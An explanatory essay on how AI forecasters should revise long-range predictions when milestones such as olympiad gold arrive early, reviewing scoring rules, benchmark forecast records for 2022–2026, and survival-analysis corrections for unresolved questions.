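# Updating long-range AI forecasts when milestones arrive early

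## What an early milestone can tell us

AI forecasters make numerical estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some ability, or of what will follow once it does. Some forecasts are about milestones, which are defined achievements such as a benchmark score or a competition medal, and these can be checked within a few years. Others are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, will arrive, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe before 2100, and these may take decades to resolve. Nobody can check the long-range forecasts yet, so people look to milestones for hints about them. A number of milestones have come sooner than forecasters expected.

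One of these was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which elite school-age mathematicians work on six hard problems and about 8% win gold. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, a group of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level by 2025. AI specialists gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* An AI system reached that level in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's own coordinators graded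 its work and gave it 35 points out of 42.

The tournament (XPT) also collected forecasts about the rest of the century (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probabilities as 1.0% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the specialists put it at 3%. How much, if at all, should the gold medal have changed the superforecasters' 20.5% forecast for AGI by 2050 and their 0.38% forecast for extinction?

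Long-range forecasts are sensitive to how the question is worded. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined in terms of cheap AI replacing human labour. That is lower than the forecast for 2050 under a different definition. Changing the wording can shift a forecast by more than an update of a few percentage points.

### Forecasts as distributions

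A forecaster who says "AGI in 2050" has usually given only the middle of a probability distribution, which spreads belief over many possible dates or scores. The median is the point with half the probability on each side, and 25% of the probability lies below the 25th percentile. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, 284 people answered a question about the olympiad, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). At one point their pooled median was April 2026, with a quarter of the probability before February 2025 and a quarter after March 2028.

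Long-range distributions are much wider, and often lopsided. The tournament's superforecasters put the median date for a system they called "advanced AI" at 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The interval extends 25 years before the median and 60 years after it.

A question resolves early if the event happens before the forecaster's median date, or if the score on a fixed date is above the forecaster's median. A forecaster with perfectly placed medians should see about half of all questions resolve early, so an early resolution is weak evidence of anything. An event to which the forecaster gave a 2.3% chance is much stronger evidence if it happens.

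Some long-range forecasts depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts gave a median date for AGI of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts gave these dates assuming, as the question required, that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the panel's unconditional median falls between those years.

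Forecasters meet two forms of question about milestones. A date question asks in what year something will happen, and a fixed-date question asks what the score will be by, say, December. In principle they are two views of one belief. If *T* is the date when the best score first reaches a level *s*, and *S(t)* is the best score anyone has achieved by date *t*, then

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*S(t)* ≥ *s*).

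The 2.3% is one point on such a curve: the probability that the date of olympiad gold falls no later than 2025.

The same expert panel answered both forms of question for one benchmark in April and May 2026. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, experts gave a median of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and members of the public 2037. Asked for the longest time horizon at that success rate by the end of 2026, they gave medians of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. While the survey was still running, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median with more than seven months left in the year and was close to the experts'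 median.

The three groups gave similar forecasts for December but very different dates for the eight-hour mark. Experts and the public were 24 minutes apart on the first question and seven years apart on the second. Because the December forecasts were so close, we can't learn much from a score of 3.1 hours, or even 5, about which group is right about the later date.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that things given a 10% chance occur about one time in ten. If the forecasts are whole distributions, we can test calibration by noting the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, while the outcomes of a forecaster who expects AI progress to be slower than it is bunch toward the fast end. Open Philanthropy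 applied this test to a tournament of AI questions on Metaculus and found no evidence of bias in either direction when it pooled all the questions.

Scoring rules grade individual forecasts, and the two in common use reward forecasters for stating what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 2.3% forecast of olympiad gold therefore scored (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score, in the version where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scored −ln(0.023) ≈ 3.8.

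The specialists' 8.6% earned a Brier score of 0.84 and a log score of 2.5. The two groups look about equally bad on the Brier score. The log score separates them more clearly because the difference between two log scores depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. When such a ratio compares the probability of an observation under two hypotheses, it is called a likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the observation should shift belief between them.

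A single bad score proves little about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred events should see about two of them happen. Good scores can also mislead. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a large catastrophe. The first catastrophe takes fifty years to arrive on average, and until it does, a forecaster who says 0% every year scores better than one who correctly says 2%.

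### What "unrelated" means

Olympiad gold and AGI are unrelated questions in the narrow sense that answering one does not settle the other. The tournament's question about advanced AI required a single system to meet four criteria, including high competency on a set of interview-level programming problems. A forecaster can directly count mastery of those problems as meeting part of the definition, but Olympiad gold was not one of the criteria.

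The medal can still be evidence about when AGI will arrive, for two reasons. First, the money, computing power and research ideas that produced the medal also affect when AGI arrives. Second, the same forecaster made both forecasts with the same assumptions and habits, so if one is wrong, the other may also be wrong. If neither connection provides any evidence, forecasters should not change the distant forecast because of the medal, however surprising it was.

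A forecast of catastrophe depends both on whether powerful AI arrives and on what happens afterwards, so an early milestone bears on it less directly. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecast, from 0.38% to above 1.5%, when asked to suppose that AGI, or AI with comparable economic effects, would arrive by 2070. On those answers, someone whom the olympiad result had completely convinced of AGI by 2070 would make the same change. No medal should convince anyone completely, so the actual change through this route must be smaller.

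### Faster progress, an easier benchmark or a slow forecaster

The olympiad surprise has at least three possible explanations, all of which can be partly true. AI may be progressing faster than the forecaster thought, in which case the forecaster should move the whole distribution for AGI earlier. The olympiad may have been easier for AI than it looked, in which case the AGI forecast should stay about the same. Or the forecaster's method may tend to give dates that are too late, in which case that forecaster should move other AI dates earlier, but forecasters who use different methods need not.

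The part of AI's speed of progress that matters for distant forecasts is the shared pace, which makes many milestones arrive early or late together. There is some sign of a shared pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that scores on a hard mathematics benchmark and a computer-use benchmark correlate with scores on three others that test programming, machine-learning research and cybersecurity, perhaps because all five draw on one underlying capability. To illustrate how a change of pace would affect a forecast, suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected advanced AI in 2060, 38 years away, and then learned that progress on everything it requires would be 25% faster than assumed. The 38 years would shrink to about 30, and the date would move to 2052.

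That calculation assumes that benchmark progress and progress toward AGI speed up together, and many forecasters disagree about this. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades off. A crucial difference between them is how much they think can be inferred from benchmarks about the distance to AGI. Someone with Erdil's view can expect both rapid benchmark gains and a late AGI date without contradiction. In the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI was analysing, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected them later.

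The evidence that a benchmark was easier than usual is unusually well documented for the 2025 olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated all five problems that AI solved that year at 25 or below, and the one it failed to solve at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had that many problems at 25 or below. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30, from a US contest, that May. Just before the olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) pointed out that medals are also an unreliable measure, because the gold threshold depends on how well the human contestants do. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, but Google's systems produced four in 2024 and earned silver.

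This excuses the 2.3% forecast less than it may seem to. An easy paper can explain why gold came in 2025 rather than 2026, but not why systems were within reach of gold by 2024, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Epoch AI was asking what someone who had followed the field learned in July 2025, and conceded that anyone unaware of AI's existing level should certainly update. A forecaster who still held a view from 2022 had three years of progress to account for, while one who had already revised after the 2024 silver medal should not count the same progress again.

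Olympiad problems in general, not just those on an easy exam, might yield to methods that matter little elsewhere. In 2024 Google's system solved its hardest problem by applying the given condition repeatedly, in what was effectively a long case-by-case analysis, whereas people would have built up abstract properties. If that were typical, forecasters in 2022 could have been right about general ability and wrong only about what the olympiad demands. Checking this requires reading the solutions, since the medal level doesn't indicate which methods were used.

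Expecting change to come too slowly is a fault in the forecaster, and Sempere describes how a good forecaster might acquire it. Assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a sound habit for questions that resolve in months, and forecasters who practise on those questions learn it, sometimes without noticing. It may be a bad habit for forecasts over decades. The tournament rewarded the habit to some extent, since across its 38 resolved questions individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change.

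But the same superforecasters overestimated progress on two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting little change would not produce those errors. If their method underestimates progress, it seems to do so on AI in particular, which makes a flaw in the method harder to distinguish from a mistake about AI's pace.

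The correction also depends on who made the forecast. AI researchers know the technology, but most have no forecasting record. The largest survey of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Standing expert panels ask the same people new questions every month or so. Platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from volunteers, who tend to be unusually interested in AI. Company leaders see the next models first and have reasons to promote them. Even superforecasters do not all use the same method. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has engaged closely with AI, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, though it used a different definition from the one that drew 1% in the tournament.

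The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the coming years might go, regularly revises its dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. For a forecaster who works this way, an early result on that benchmark changes the predicted date of the later milestone by a rule chosen beforehand, whereas the superforecasters of 2022 had no such rule connecting olympiad gold to AGI.

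## Which AI forecasts came early, on time or late

Forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast, but the size of the error has varied widely. People who follow the field closely have predicted the next year's benchmark scores fairly well. Almost everyone expected progress on unsolved mathematics problems to come much later than it did, and most outside forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to grow more slowly than it did. Company leaders have mostly predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

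The record of resolved AI forecasts is short, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, lists this among the field's main weaknesses. Only 69 of the 111 questions in the Metaculus tournament that showed no overall bias had resolved when Prieto scored it in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Most of the other evidence comes from a few exercises in which organisers recorded many people's forecasts in advance.

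### MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran one of the first contests to forecast AI benchmark scores. In August 2021 he paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Later forecasters also used two of these benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether a system could recognise what happens in short videos and classify images altered to fool it.

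The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, close to the 52% they expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Video recognition was slightly above the forecast, at 75.3% against 73.0%, while progress on altered images was slower than forecast, at 66.6% against 70.4%.

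The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high, and the jump would have counted against the forecast for 2023 instead. A single fixed date is a poor test of a forecaster when scores jump like this.

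The forecasters also had little reason to work hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026. AI reached that score in 2022.

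The next year's forecasts were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making forecasts for June 2023, and published them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), MATH came in a little below his median (41st percentile) and MMLU a little above (66th percentile). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a range that included the MATH result, but they were far off on MMLU. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

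Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, so his reasoning can be checked too. On MATH, he could easily imagine a gain of 14 percentage points, and by his count the gain was 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened. He also made two errors that partly offset each other. He overlooked that companies would train larger models on more data, and he did not consider that a new model might have less mathematical training than the old one.

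The existential risk tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, so its participants were forecasting the same benchmarks at about the same time. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Hadshar explains that the organisers rewarded accuracy and also paid for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. There were few AI experts, and only five to nine of them answered the questions about the arrival of AGI or advanced AI. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Those who stayed may be an unusual group.

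The experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. With the olympiad included, the Forecasting Research Institute calculates averages of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. If these are the chances of a result at least that good, a forecaster with accurate medians would have averaged about 50%, so both groups underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters more so.

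Some of the gap between the groups came from how closely they followed the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, though Minerva had reached 50% around the time that stage was ending. Steinhardt suggests the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage. A forecaster who hasn't noticed a recent result will seem to underestimate future progress, even though part of the error is about what AI can already do.

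Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate. Both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, and the experts did so by more. A simple algorithm that extended the current trend beat individual forecasters from both groups, and the participants' pooled medians did not clearly beat the algorithm.

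### Benchmark scores for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Respondents were also unusually worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The table shows how their forecasts did, using Epoch AI's scoring. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the result.

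| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
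| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, about what you would expect from well-calibrated forecasters. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so that row's interval figure may be a little high. Two median forecasts were almost exactly right. The one for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low.

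The respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts gave two main reasons for expecting a lower score. Some thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group was wrong about what companies would publish but may have been right about how fast the models were improving.

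Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing quickly until they approached a ceiling near 90%. They reasoned that companies were competing hard on this benchmark and that scores on other benchmarks had often risen that way. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and remains slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the result, but forecasts shifted sharply while the survey was open. During that time, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's analyst overestimated by more, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year and that 75% was a reasonable forecast. The analyst now attributes this partly to reading too much into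 o3. The early result moved these forecasts in the right direction but too far, even though they were for the same benchmark.

A difference of a few points in either direction may mean little, because the measurements are uncertain. OpenAI measured 24% for o3 in its own tests, whereas Epoch AI's highest figure for that model was 18.7%. The RE-Bench result covers one Google model on five of the seven tasks, so a rival might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

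### Benchmark scores for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from a broader group of specialists. Its 339 experts, from industry, academia and elsewhere, make new forecasts every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI progress had passed several of the panel's forecasts for December 2026 well before that date.

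| Question for the end of 2026 | Forecast | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | 33% just after the experts' survey, 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | about 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
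| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The most dramatic result was in programming, where experts surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 gave a median forecast of 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed, so progress the experts expected to take five years took a few weeks.

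But 33% meant five problems out of 15. A reader noted in a comment on that post that four earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and the 53% that Todd cites would be eight problems. The experts were clearly too slow, but a 15-problem test is too small to establish that they were five years too slow.

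Two groups predicted scores on the FrontierMath benchmark. AI Digest's respondents, answering around the start of 2025, expected 40% by the end of that year and were right. Todd answered in August 2025, with several more months of evidence, and expected 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the LEAP panel expected even less. The same result was on time for one group and more than a year early for the other. Faster AI progress between the two sets of forecasts doesn't explain the difference, since the score at the end of 2025 matched the first group's forecast.

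Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new one continued. He had also been adding percentage points when he should have been multiplying. If a score is doubling at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the second step to run from 10% to 12% will be too slow even if the pace never changes. (The rule breaks down near 100%, where scores have to level off.)

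Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate. Of the formal forecasts he scored, three were inside his intervals and two were much too slow. He underestimated progress on particular benchmarks even though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Some of the numbers he gave then for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

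### Unsolved mathematics problems

Forecasters made their largest errors on famous open problems. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before AI systems became useful for research.

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, who gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) set a lower bar, asking 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about AI either solving a Millennium problem or substantially helping to solve one. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Aigazine. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5%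 chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The researchers' median implied a wait of about 29 years, but OpenAI's solution came in less than two, a much larger error than any in the benchmark record. The LEAP experts did better because they gave success within a few years a real chance, but they still thought it unlikely to happen so soon. Their 20% comes to about 4% a year if spread evenly through the end of 2030. The 5% forecast from the summer of 2026 covered only about half a year, so it implied a yearly rate more than twice as high, and for a harder version of the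 question. Forecasters seem to have moved toward expecting a solution sooner, though not nearly far enough, and the two groups were not the same people.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is hard to weigh without knowing how his other predictions turned out.

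Todd attributes his miss partly to FrontierMath, which he had not expected AI to master so quickly. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. If others made the same assumption, one mistaken belief about mathematics could explain much of the error. The researchers, the panel and the summer forecasters were also all wrong about the same event, which is much weaker evidence than errors about three separate events would be.

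### Revenue, work and risk ratings

Revenue grew much faster in 2025 than AI Digest's respondents expected, although part of their error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of about 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the December figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point may explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times in a year.

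Outside forecasters were again too cautious in 2026. Even the aggressive *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Others have been too optimistic. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and in October he thought this might be too high. That month TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an AI news digest from a site that tracks public predictions. OpenAI could miss those projections while the industry as a whole beat the superforecasters' numbers.

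Forecasts about work came closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, within Todd's interval. Todd and most others also expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. AI Digest's respondents overestimated how quickly public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half.

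These results fit the common view that AI is becoming impressive faster than useful, except for revenue, which measures use and grew faster than almost anyone predicted. But revenue can grow quickly while AI's effect on the whole economy remains small, because even $100 billion a year is a tiny share of world output.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people with little training. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be resolved because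 OpenAI dropped the category. Because OpenAI sets these ratings itself, respondents had to predict the company's judgement as well as its models' abilities.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Public predictions with deadlines provide the clearest cases of forecasts that expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 such predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold came true. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk wrongly predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site also lists as missed a forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth miss was an older forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make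 radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The site looks for the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd is more generous to company leaders. He finds that when they expected something within six months, allowing six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Both assessments can be right, because a forecaster can miss nearly every deadline and still predict well what will come next.

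*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has come closer than most of these predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compared it with events in August 2026 and concluded that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, reality would have been roughly two to five months behind the scenario by then. The same people wrote both, but Todd also considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

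Progress slower than the scenario does not show that its writers' median dates were too early. Todd notes that the scenario describes the course of events they thought most likely, the mode of their distribution, and that their medians were later. Forecasts of dates usually have a long late tail, which pulls the median later than the mode. Someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for a milestone can still think it will probably come after 2027. Judging whether the writers expected progress too soon requires comparing events with their full distributions.

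## Why early results are counted before late ones

Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that AI would probably reach some milestone in 2030. If AI reaches it in 2024, everyone can see that year that the predicted date was too late. If AI won't reach it until 2036, the predicted date was too early, but nobody can know that until 2030 has passed. Anyone who checks the record in 2026 will therefore find forecasts with dates that were too late, while many with dates that were too early won't have been proven wrong yet.

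Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem. "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve yes tomorrow but can't resolve no until the end of 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it has to be yes, because no one could confirm a no until 2040.

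Counting early results before late ones can make even perfect forecasts look wrong. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by its deadline. Whenever he checked the record before the last deadline, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. Once every deadline had passed, the forecasts matched the outcomes.

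Lehmann's real-world example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published for California in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecasts gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Those earthquakes already look like a miss, but the areas that have stayed quiet can't count in the forecasts' favour until the 30 years end in 2038.

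### A hundred milestones

A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a median date ten years away and a 20% chance of arriving within three years. After three years, about 20 milestones would have arrived, all at least seven years early, and none of the other 80 or so could be late yet. Someone who looked only at the resolved questions would see about 20 forecasts that put the date too late and none that put it too early, even though the forecaster made no systematic error.

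Until year ten, every resolved question is one whose milestone arrived early. By then about 50 milestones have arrived, and the remaining 50 all become late at the same time.

To test the forecaster for bias after three years, we compare the number of milestones that have arrived with the 20 the forecaster expected by then. If 35 have arrived, progress has been faster than forecast. Assuming the chance of arrival is the same every year, 35 arrivals in three years imply a median of about five years instead of ten. If only eight have arrived, progress has been slower than forecast, even though all eight came early.

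Some of the variation is due to chance. If the milestones are independent, the count will usually fall between 12 and 28, so a count of 35 would be hard to explain by chance. A count of 35 would be weaker evidence if the milestones tend to arrive early or late together.

### Correcting for unresolved questions

The simplest correction is to add up the forecaster's probabilities that each milestone would arrive by today, and compare the total with the number that did. Dillon made this kind of comparison in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, for 41 questions about when AI milestones would arrive. Seven had resolved, six of them before the crowd's median date and five before its 25th percentile. On those figures, the crowd seems to have badly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

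But the crowd had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Even the lowest probabilities consistent with Dillon's groupings imply that nearly six of those 11 would resolve, and only four did. Three of the other 30 resolved, which is hard to interpret because Dillon knew only that each had less than a 25% chance. If anything, the crowd had expected progress too soon. The evidence is weak, partly because one question writer had left up to 40 AI questions overdue, so some events may have happened without being recorded.

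When forecasts have different ages, we can borrow a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Some patients are still alive when a medical study ends, so researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long. Statisticians call such cases censored, and an unresolved forecast is censored in the same way. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses this partial information:

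S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all event times tᵢ ≤ t.

Here dᵢ is the number of events at time tᵢ, nᵢ is the number of cases still under observation just before tᵢ, and S(t) is the estimated share of cases in which the event has not happened by time t.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 milestone forecasts are ten years old and the other 50 are three years old. Within three years of the forecasts, 20 of the milestones arrive, 10 from each group, which leaves 80% outstanding. The 40 newer forecasts still open then drop out of the calculation, because their fourth year hasn't happened yet. Of the 40 older ones, 15 arrive between years three and ten, which leaves 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.625 gives 0.5, so the estimated median is ten years, which matches the forecaster's. If we had ignored the open forecasts, we would have had only 35 results, all early. We would have estimated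 that only 35% of milestones arrive within ten years if we had counted the open forecasts as failures.

Forecasts for real milestones have different medians, and Lehmann points out that survival analysis usually deals with a population of similar things, whereas forecasts can be about unrelated events. We can handle this by measuring time in percentiles of the forecaster's own distribution. If a forecast gave a 30% chance of arrival by today and the milestone hasn't arrived, we treat it as censored at the 30th percentile. A calibrated forecaster should see about 30% of milestones arrive by their 30th percentile, whatever the dates are.

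Lehmann's remedy is to drop every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already been answered. He tried this on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised how often events happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect should be much larger in a collection of long-range AI questions, where most deadlines are years away. Dropping those questions would leave little to score, so Lehmann prefers forecasts that give a probability for each year, which anyone can check at any time.

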